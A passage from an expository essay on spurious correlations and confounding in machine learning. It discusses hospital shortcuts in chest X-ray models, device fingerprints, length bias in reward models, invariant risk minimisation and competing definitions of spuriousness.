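In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in real hospitals. They suspected confounding was the cause, and had posted an earlier version titled *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018).

They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network. They trained neural networks on X-rays from one or two of the systems and tested them on new X-rays from the same source and from elsewhere. They mainly measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly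 chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Sorting patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. It partly used the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, which appears in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves to identify the source.

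The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mainly shows that the internal test overstated the network's performance, not how much confounding harmed it. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each hospital's X-rays separately, it scored only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than in either of the places its training data came from. The figure of 0.931 was high because many of the comparisons behind it set a sick patient from Mount Sinai against a healthy one from NIH, and recognising the hospital is enough to get those right.

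A second experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. Zech and colleagues assembled five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The cohorts all had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed only in how the cases were split between the two hospital systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
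|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well on data from its training hospitals and on data from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on data from its training hospitals. Networks trained on the four unbalanced cohorts all did worse in Indiana than the one trained on the balanced cohort, which suggests that the imbalance made them generalize worse as well as inflating their scores on the training hospitals. The evidence for worse generalization is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most unbalanced.

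The hospitals' pneumonia rates differed for at least two reasons. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also more liberal, because a scan counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. So the hospital affected the label through both how ill its patients were and how their scans were labeled. The common-cause account covers both, since the network learns to predict the label and not the disease itself.

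Training on data from a single hospital does not fully remove confounding. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their X-rays apart every time.

### The same failure in newer models

Eight years later, *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) showed that differences between two machines of the same model can bias neural networks, just as differences between hospitals can. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and detects the ultrasound they produce, which can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The study covered 295 people, about half of them with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.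 Some were scanned on one machine and some on the other.

Broken sensors and electrical noise gave each machine's images a recognisable pattern. Bender and colleagues corrected for these as well as they could, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0, compared with about 0.77 for diagnosing the disease. They then selected training sets with different correlations between the machine and the disease. With a correlation of 0, the network made about the same errors on both machines. At 0.25 it was noticeably biased, and at 1 it based its predictions entirely on the machine.

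A correlation of 0.25 is not extreme. In the two-hospital example, the correlation between hospital and disease is 0.35, and in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data it is about 0.49. Bender and colleagues add that a small study can acquire such a correlation by chance. One weakness of their study is that the two machines were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

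The problem persists in large pretrained models. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models pretrained on microscope images of tissue. It used four cancer classification tasks, each with slides from two medical centres, and gradually strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis in the training data while keeping the test data free of it. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, across models and datasets, but by different amounts. Two models pretrained on images combined with text largely kept their accuracy at distinguishing two types of breast cancer, even when the link was strong.

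These experiments are better evidence for the confounding view than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that X-ray models did well on data from their own source and consistently badly on other public datasets, whatever their architecture. But such datasets differ in patients, equipment, labelling and other ways, any of which could lower accuracy without a common cause. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, addressed this problem with methods from epidemiology. They estimated each patient's probability of disease from the clinical context before the X-ray, then matched or reweighted patients so that the context no longer predicted the label. The models did worse on the adjusted data, so part of their apparent skill had depended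 on the link between context and label.

### When the common cause is the target

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) extends the confounding model beyond hospitals to detectors of fake speech. In its causal diagram, either a human voice or a speech generator produces a clip. This source determines the label, "real" or "fake", and leaves two kinds of trace in the sound. Some traces are intrinsic to synthesis, such as anomalies in the sound wave, and others are incidental, such as unnatural pauses.

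They say a detector has a "confounded shortcut dependency" when the incidental trace is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation carries information about that trace beyond what the intrinsic traces provide. To look for such a dependency, they added four seconds of silence or noise to the beginning or end of each clip, which cannot change how a generator synthesised the speech. For one detector, this raised a standard measure of the detector's errors to between 44 and 67 times its original value. Filtering out some frequencies raised it to at most 34 times the original value, and adding background noise to at most about 6 times.

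The test may have a flaw. The detector takes in only about four seconds of sound, so if Rubio and colleagues padded the clips before cutting them to length, silence at the beginning would have pushed out almost all of the speech. Padding at the end avoids this problem, and every type of padding multiplied the cost by at least 44. Filtering harmed a less accurate detector's performance more than padding did, so silence was not the main weakness of every model.

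It is also odd to call the source of the clip a confounder, because the source is what the detector is supposed to detect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word in a similar way for a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds and learns to rely on the background. A bird's appearance and abilities affect where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so the survey calls these characteristics the confounder, even though they are what the designer wants the model to use.

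An epidemiologist would handle a confounder by comparing cases within each of its levels. In the hospital example, this still leaves something to classify, because each hospital has both sick and healthy patients. But a set of clips that all come from human voices contains no fakes to detect. The difference is that the model should ignore the hospital but predict the source of a clip. The survey adds that some machine learning papers cause further confusion by using "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, such as the background. It recommends calling this a shortcut feature and keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning.

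Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, make a similar complaint about their own field, which predicts the age of people or animals from molecular data such as gene activity. They define a confounder as a cause of both the input and the target, and say an earlier study was therefore wrong to call gender a confounder in age prediction. Gender can affect gene activity, but it doesn't affect how long ago someone was born. If the women in a dataset happen to be older than the men, a model may still learn a misleading association, but that association comes from who was included in the dataset.

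Gene activity does not determine a person's age either, so there is no effect of gene activity on age for gender to confound. Paul and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from training a model to predict chronological age and then interpreting its output as a hidden state of biological ageing, which genes and environment could well affect. They advise against speaking of confounders in prediction unless someone has specified a causal effect to estimate. This seems right. The marker on the scans meets that condition only trivially, since its effect on disease is plainly zero and nobody building a pneumonia detector needs to estimate it.

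### Reward models

Reward models meet the condition properly. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to predict these choices. If x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers and r is the score, the usual assumption is that

Pr(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

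A researcher could measure the causal effect of an answer's properties on a rater's choice by making the answer friendlier or more technical and seeing whether raters choose it more often. Developers need to estimate these effects correctly because training the chatbot on the reward model's scores changes its answers. If good answers tend to be long and the reward model scores answers higher for length itself, the chatbot may learn to write longer answers that are no better. Similarly, giving smokers matches instead of lighters would not prevent lung cancer, because lighters are associated with cancer only through smoking.

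Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use potential outcomes to describe the problem. The exposure is the prompt and the two answers, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each rater has a potential choice for every possible prompt and pair of answers, but researchers observe only the choices for the texts the rater saw. The observed preferences equal the causal ones if the three conditions from epidemiology hold: consistency, exchangeability and positivity.

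Exchangeability fails easily because the people who rate answers often write the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and prefer detailed answers full of jargon. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a technical answer to a question about drug interactions beats a plain one with 80% of experts and 30% of other people, and 90% of those who ask such questions are experts. The technical answer then wins 75% of the recorded comparisons. If only 20% of all users are experts, it would win 40% if all users asked the question. The 35-point difference is confounding in the strict sense, because expertise affects both the exposure and the outcome.

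Their main experiment uses a public dataset with two groups of prompts. Raters had judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness, and answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels that judged each answer by the other standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the rater's goal matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, the reward models did well on new matching examples, but on mismatched ones, such as a harmful prompt judged for helpfulness, all three types of model they tried were right just under 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on mismatched examples rose as the training data included more of them.

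Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a study of confounding, but the models received the rater's goal as an input, so the goal was no longer a confounder. The remaining problem is a failure of positivity, as in a factory that never hires smokers. When the rater's goal perfectly matched the type of prompt, the training data contained no one who judged a harmful prompt for helpfulness, so the models had to predict such a person's choices without any examples. Ordinary preference data doesn't record the rater's goal, so confounding and the positivity failure occur together.

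Strong correlations between the properties of answers lower a reward model's accuracy even without a confounder. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the correct reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters following instructions, and varied the correlation between these two qualities in the training data. Trained on data with no correlation, the reward model chose correctly in 69.3% of new comparisons like those in training, and in 64.5% of comparisons where the two qualities were negatively correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset they used was 0.63.

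### Is length a confounder?

Most work on spurious features in reward models concerns length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a hidden variable, the user's engagement, improves the quality of an answer and also makes it longer:

length ← engagement → quality → rater's choice

Raters care only about quality, but the reward model has just a noisy measurement of quality, along with the exact length. Suppose quality and length each equal engagement plus some independent noise, the measurement adds further noise to quality, and engagement and each noise term have a variance of 1. Let the rater's preference be twice the quality. If w₁ is the weight that a linear reward model gives to measured quality and w₂ the weight it gives to length, the best fit satisfies

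3w₁ + w₂ = 4

w₁ + 2w₂ = 2

The solution is w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.4. Each extra unit of length earns 0.4 points of reward, although no rater cares about length. With an exact measurement of quality, the 3 in the first equation would be a 2, and the weights would be 2 and 0. Measuring quality exactly closes the back-door path, and measuring it badly closes it only in part. (Adjusting for lighters did the same in the factories when nobody had recorded who smoked.)

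Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, published in 2025, reports a correlation between score and length of 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for a model trained to reduce the bias. These figures don't measure how much of the correlation is spurious, because even a perfect reward model would show a positive correlation if the better answers in the test set were also longer.

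*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that human preference judgments are "systematically confounded by output length". Whether this is confounding in the strict sense depends on which effect researchers want to estimate. If they want the effect of quality on raters' choices, and raters also like long answers for their own sake, length can be a confounder. If they want the effect of length, the raters' taste for long answers is the effect itself, not a bias in estimating it. Developers may want a reward model without this taste, but that is an objection to what raters prefer. The paper also cites evidence that some of the preference is reasonable. Two methods of weakening the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

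Length is also a vague exposure. A writer can lengthen an answer by adding a missing step or by repeating the conclusion, and raters will probably react differently to each, so a rater has no single potential choice for "the longer version". *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and that it helps to separate how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains. Its test uses school mathematics questions, where short and long answers can be equally correct. For each question, the reward model scores a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. An older model favoured verbosity, while some state-of-the-art models penalised it.

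## Definitions of spuriousness by failure in new data or by purpose

Moonlight helps forecast the tides, and a marker on a hospital scan helps predict disease, but only because each pair has a common cause. The confounding account therefore treats the two correlations alike. However, a model that relies on the marker fails at a new hospital, while one that relies on moonlight would still work in fifty years.

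Many researchers define spuriousness without mentioning confounding. Some call a feature spurious if its relation to the label changes from one environment to another. Others say that whether a feature is spurious depends on what the designer wants the model to do.

### A common cause that is safe to use

In Bell and Wang's example, moonlight and tidal range have a nonlinear relationship. Tidal range is largest around the new moon and the full moon, when nights are darkest and brightest, and smallest around the half moons. A flexible model could learn to predict tidal range from moonlight using a few months of records. The pattern will hold next year because the sun, the Earth and the moon will keep moving as they do now.

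Nothing comparable keeps the marker's association stable. The hospitals' habits and mix of patients could change next year, and both may differ elsewhere. For prediction, whether an association comes from a common cause matters less than whether the links to that cause stay the same.

The best argument for defining spuriousness by instability is that a developer who discarded every feature that shares a cause with the label would lose a lot of safe information. For example, the developer would have to discard barometer readings, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it.

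Moonlight predicts tidal range reliably only under some conditions. On a cloudy night with a half moon, a light meter reads darkness, so the model forecasts a large tidal range when the real one is small. The association is stable across clear nights away from street lamps, and whether that is enough depends on what the forecaster needs.

### Core and spurious parts of the input

Arjovsky and colleagues put the idea informally: a correlation is spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. Split the input into two parts, core and spurious, and let y be the target. The parts earn these names if two conditions hold:

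in training, the spurious part and y are dependent given the core part

in deployment, the spurious part and y are independent given the core part

The spurious part therefore adds information about y only during training. The hospital marker is spurious in this sense. In the pooled training data, a scan with a marker is more likely to come from a sick patient than a scan without one, even if both show the same shadow on the lungs. At the third hospital every scan has a marker, so the marker does not help identify who is ill.

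Tanaka and colleagues study programs that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Some of these programs use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order can't affect how well they do. The researchers trained a model to predict which of two such programs would win on a given problem, using numerical summaries of the function. When they stretched the values in the test problems, the model's R², roughly the share of the variation it explained, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to summaries that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both the original and the stretched problems. Since the programs behaved exactly as before, the first model must have relied on information that the programs ignore. Researchers can rarely be this certain, because in fields such as radiology they can't prove which changes to an image leave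 the diagnosis the same.

However, this definition misses some cases. Suppose a new hospital marks only the scans of healthy patients. The marker is then informative in deployment, so it isn't spurious under the second condition, but a model trained on the old scans would do even worse. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) covers this case. It defines the core part of the input as the part whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and the spurious part as the part whose distribution given the label differs.

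Other researchers reverse the condition and ask whether the label has the same probability given the feature. The two versions can give opposite results. Examples from earlier sections are the two workforces with no dust, where 60% and 20% of workers smoke, and the two hospitals where 40% and 10% of patients have the disease.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smokers who get lung disease | 20% | 20% |
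| Share of people with lung disease who smoke | 86% | 50% |
| Share of sick patients with a shadow on the scan | 80% | 80% |
| Share of patients with a shadow who are sick | 73% | 31% |

The shadow is a core feature and smoking is spurious if the feature's distribution given the label has to stay fixed, but the reverse is true if the label's probability given the feature has to stay fixed. Yet smoking causes the disease and the shadow is a symptom of it, and a doctor would want a model to use both. A definition that says only that "the relation to the label changes" is incomplete, because a feature and a label have more than one relation.

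### Invariant risk minimisation

The best-known method based on this view is invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses the label's probability given the features. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, which destroys any record of what varied between sources. IRM keeps the sources apart as separate environments. It looks for a representation Φ of the input for which a single classifier w is the best possible in every environment at once:

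minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be a best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve, because every constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty:

minimise Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

In this version, Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a number that multiplies it. If scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w isn't zero, and a penalty is added. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

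Arjovsky and colleagues ran their main test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as below 5 or not. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

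A simplified calculation shows why IRM should reject colour. Write the label and the colour as +1 or −1, use the squared error as the loss, and let the model output c for one colour and −c for the other. The slope is then 2c(c − m), where m is the average product of colour and label. This average is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so no value of c except zero removes the penalty in both. For the shape of the digit m is 0.5 in both environments, and c = 0.5 removes the penalty completely. (So does c = 0, a model that ignores the picture. Only the ordinary loss term rules that out.)

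The results with neural networks followed this pattern:

| | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy came fairly close to that of a model trained without colour, even though colour was not specified as the problem. IRM lost 16.6 percentage points of accuracy in the training environments and gained 49.8 in the test environment. A developer who cares about average accuracy, and expects either the old pattern or the reversed one, should prefer IRM only if the probability of reversal is above about 25%.

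### How many environments are enough?

Two environments were enough for the digits because there was only one misleading feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed what happens with more misleading features in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They call these features "environmental" because they think people use the word "spurious" inconsistently.

Here is a small example of the problem. Suppose photographs of cows and camels come from two countries and have two misleading properties, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky. Each property has an average of m for cows and −m for camels, with a variance of 1, and the two are independent for a given animal. In the first country m is 1 for greenness and 3 for brightness. In the second it is 2 for greenness and 1 for brightness. Both links vary, so IRM would reject either property on its own. But consider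 the score

2 × greenness + brightness

For cows, the score averages 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 in the first country and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 in the second. For camels, it averages −5 in both, and its variance is also the same in both countries. The best classifier based on this score is therefore identical in the two countries, so IRM would not rule it out. In a new country where m is −1 for both properties, the classifier would misclassify about nine in ten pictures.

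A third training country would normally reveal the problem with the score, because the same combination would have to balance three pairs of numbers instead of two. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear models. IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, it selects a solution that relies on some of those features and has a lower training loss than the right predictor. Photographs and X-rays presumably have far more misleading properties than there are environments to train on.

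Their result for nonlinear models is worse for IRM. They constructed a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal predictor and has a tiny penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well under IRM, but does not show that training will find it.

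### How invariance methods perform

The first large comparison was also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven datasets to test methods designed to predict well in new environments, and found that careful ordinary training matched the best of them. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists two later benchmarks with similar results. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that IRM's performance depends on the amount of data and on how common and strong the spurious correlation is, which limits its advantage in practice.

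IRM can still work well under the right conditions. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, with misleading correlations that they created in three ways. Each correlation varied in strength between two training environments and was reversed in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data.

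One of their three ways was a hidden common cause of the label and a feature in the text. The feature failed to follow the cause 1% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in the other. IRM could discard the feature because this rate differed between environments. If the rate had been 1% in both, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting anything, even though the common cause would still have been there.

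These tests were favourable because each had one designated shortcut whose correlation was completely reversed, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model. They also describe an earlier study of whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little there when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Building such environments requires already knowing which feature to suspect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments don't vary in the right respects.

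### Which environments count?

The definition has the same problem as the method. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible distribution, so no feature could be stable everywhere. Even the lung shadow would fail in a hospital with a broken scanner. At the other extreme, if the model is used only in the two hospitals that supplied its training data, and nothing changes there, the marker is stable and improves its predictions. Similarly, Tanaka and colleagues' model that used every feature did much better on their ordinary test problems than the one restricted to invariant features. The extra features in the full model are spurious only if the definition also requires stability on the stretched problems.

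Arjovsky and colleagues specify which environments count. They allow hypothetical ones, including some where we "switch off the Sun", but require each to come from a valid intervention. A valid intervention may change almost anything, as long as the label's expected value given its direct causes stays the same and the label's random variation stays within bounds. They state that a predictor is invariant across all these environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label.

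But with such a wide set of environments, the view loses the advantage that made it attractive. Floodlighting a beach is a valid intervention, because it does not change the moon's effect on the water. Moonlight is then no longer invariant, so the tidal forecast relies on a spurious correlation after all. The lung shadow is spurious too, since it is an effect of the disease. The view now amounts to a causal definition, and the analyst needs a causal diagram to apply it, which nobody has for the pixels of a photograph.

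A more sensible set would contain the environments where people will use the model. Someone has to predict these environments, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify them. A "natural" shift could mean photographs from another city or another continent, and a correlation may hold in one but not the other.

In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz extends the case for invariance to truth in general, arguing that the truth of a statement depends on its invariance across relevant transformations of the environment, not on its probability. A lie that people repeat a million times becomes likely to appear in a language model's training data, but it is still false. The argument depends on which transformations count as relevant. The essay quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, for whom isolating the relevant features of a problem is equivalent to defining the transformations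 that leave the problem essentially the same. In the example of the cows and camels, a researcher who counts beaches and pastures as environments of the same problem is also deciding that the background is irrelevant. Data from places that no one selected for the purpose can still surprise a researcher, as the pneumonia scans did. But a researcher who doesn't know whether the background matters can't find out by choosing environments where it varies.

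### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In practice, researchers justify calling a correlation spurious in several ways. Bell and Wang searched a database of scientific papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 machine learning papers that were free to read and had been cited by other work. They examined a random 200, of which 49 were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited papers from the bibliographies. In these 65 papers, they identified four recurring reasons for objecting to a correlation. They then applied these categories to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, bringing the total to 287.

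| Reason | A model should use only correlations that | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | aren't socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | are causal | 12 | 4% |

A paper can appear in more than one row. The figure of 4% may understate the use of causal definitions, because the search terms didn't include "confounder", and papers that use only that word may be more likely to discuss causes. The categories are also hard to separate. For example, Bell and Wang place a quotation from Arjovsky and colleagues, whose theory defines environments causally, in the generalisation category. Still, most of these papers clearly don't rely on the confounding view when they call something spurious.

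The metal token in the pneumonia study counts as spurious for all four reasons. It is irrelevant to the lungs, it fails at other hospitals, a doctor wouldn't use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. In other cases, only some of the reasons apply. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so a comment that mentions one is more likely to be toxic. Bell and Wang call this correlation true and stable, but a filter that relies on it will delete harmless posts by and about gay people. In a popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so models that classify hair colour tend to use gender. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, though Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm.

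Human-likeness seems the weakest of the four reasons. People from different cultures differ in some aspects of visual perception, so there may be no single human way of doing the task. Developers of medical models often want their models to do better than doctors, which may require evidence that doctors can't see.

### Relevance to the task

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines spuriousness in terms of relevance. A task maps a set of input features to a target, and the relevant features are those that solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, and a model that bases its decisions on such a correlation has learned a shortcut.

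The definition covers both correlations that exist in the world and correlations created by data collection. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so the link between bird and background exists in the world. If every waterbird picture in a dataset carries a photographer's signature, that link exists only because of how someone collected the pictures. Both links are spurious if the designer wants the model to classify by the bird itself. If the designer wants it to classify by habitat instead, the background becomes relevant and the bird's own features become spurious, even though the pictures and correlations are the same.

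Under this definition, even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, required the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label and to occur with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that the strength of a correlation shouldn't determine whether it is spurious. This seems right, because if every waterbird picture had the signature and no landbird picture did, the signature would be at its most misleading, and no one could tell from the training data.

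The definition's weakness is that it takes the set of relevant features as given. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of someone holding up a tench, a freshwater fish. Only the fish seems relevant because the correct label is "tench", but ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person". If it did, the person could be relevant too, so which features count as relevant depends as much on the available labels as on the picture.

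### How a judgement of spuriousness could be wrong

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". Designers can still be mistaken about whether a feature is spurious, because they can be wrong about what serves their own purposes, so the question is worth arguing about.

Staff at Mount Sinai used portable X-ray machines for patients too unstable to be moved. In an invented example, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 9 for patients in general, a portable scan multiplies them by 3, and a shadow on the lungs multiplies them by 4. A patient with both has odds of 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. A hospital that uses a model to decide which scans to read first, and gives it only the scans, should want it to take account of the machine. Removing that feature as spurious would be a mistake, and the hospital could show this by comparing the model with and without it on its own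 patients.

Suppose a doctor already knows that the patient is too ill to move, and consults the model for an independent opinion on the lungs. If the model has already taken the machine into account and the doctor multiplies the odds by 3 again, the result is 36 to 9, or 80%, because the doctor has counted the same evidence twice. For this purpose the machine is a spurious feature, even if its link to pneumonia never changes and the model is never used outside the hospital.

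A definition based on purpose can therefore allow judgments of spuriousness to be wrong, provided that someone states the purpose separately from the judgment, including who will use the predictions, for what decisions, and with what other information. Whether a feature helps is then largely a question of fact. If the only purpose is accuracy in a known set of places, whether the feature helps depends on how it behaves in those places, and the definition based on stability becomes a special case of the one based on purpose.

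Researchers can measure how many harmless posts the toxicity filter deletes and whose they are, and a designer who thinks the burden falls equally on everyone may be wrong. But how much unfairness to accept in return for catching more abuse is an ethical question that facts alone don't settle. The platform's owners and the people whose posts are deleted may answer it differently, and the definition in terms of intended use leaves open whose intentions count. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with different interests, including users and developers, should each define the tests that a model has to pass.

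## Do spurious features and confounders have the same causal structure?

A developer who calls the marker on a scan a "confounder", rather than just "irrelevant" to the classifier's purpose, is making a claim about causes. The claim makes sense only if one part of the machine learning problem is treated as the exposure and another as the outcome. A classifier has input features, a label and an output, and researchers have assigned the two roles among these in at least three ways. The table illustrates them with the example of the two hospitals.

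| Exposure | Outcome | Confounder | What this captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature (marker) | Label (disease) | Common cause (hospital) | The marker predicts disease without affecting it | The core feature has no role |
| Core feature (shadow) | Label (disease) | Spurious feature (marker) | The designer wants the model to learn from the shadow alone | The marker causes neither the shadow nor the disease, and the shadow doesn't cause the disease |
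| Any feature | The model's output | None, if someone edits that feature and nothing else | How far the model relies on the feature | Whether the model should rely on it |

The definitions from epidemiology fit best if the spurious feature is treated as the exposure. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* includes a simulation with these roles. A hidden variable raises the outcome and also moves a spurious feature, upwards in one environment and downwards in another. A model fitted in one environment relies on the feature, and its squared error is about 18 times as large in the other. The hidden variable is the confounder and the feature is the exposure, so it is a mistake to call the feature "the confounder". That mistake can lead someone to adjust for the wrong variable. If the hospital is the confounder and a mark on the scan is the exposure, comparing scans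 within each hospital removes the confounding, but comparing marked scans only with other marked scans leaves no variation in the exposure to study.

Other researchers treat the core feature as the exposure and the spurious feature as the confounder. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) does this for chest X-rays. Its diagram contains causal features that "truly determine the outcome", such as the patchy opacities typical of pneumonia, and spurious ones, such as metal tokens in the corner of the image. The paper then uses back-door adjustment to estimate the effect of the causal features on the disease label. This reflects the designer's aim of basing predictions on the lungs. But a token doesn't cause opacities or pneumonia. At most it indicates which hospital took the scan, so adjusting for it may remove only part of the hospital's influence.

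If the outcome is the model's own output, researchers can observe both potential outcomes. They can run the model on a scan with the marker and again with the marker painted out, whereas they can't observe how Zeus would have fared without his transplant. The model in the two-hospital example would give a marked scan with a shadow a 70% probability of disease, and the same scan without the marker 37%. This difference of 33 percentage points is a real effect of the marker on the output, not confounding, even though the marker has no effect on the disease.

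Confounding can return if researchers only compare existing inputs. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, starts with features associated with a higher rate of some predicted label. Texts with the feature may differ from other texts in other ways, so the method generates versions of the same texts without the feature. It counts the feature as a cause of the prediction only if removing it lowers the label's probability by an amount that is both large enough and statistically significant.

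*Causal-HalBench* (2025) applies the same idea to vision-language models that report objects an image doesn't contain. It changes some of the visual content and averages the effect on the model's response. The paper describes this as isolating "the causal effect of spurious correlations", though strictly it measures the effect of the image's content.

Editing can't show what a model should rely on. Removing the shadow instead of the marker would lower the prediction from 70% to 13%, and doctors would worry if the prediction didn't fall.

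### When the label causes the input

*DDB* (2025), a paper on rebalancing image datasets, claims that core features "causally determine the correct label", while spurious features correlate with it mainly because of peculiarities in the dataset.

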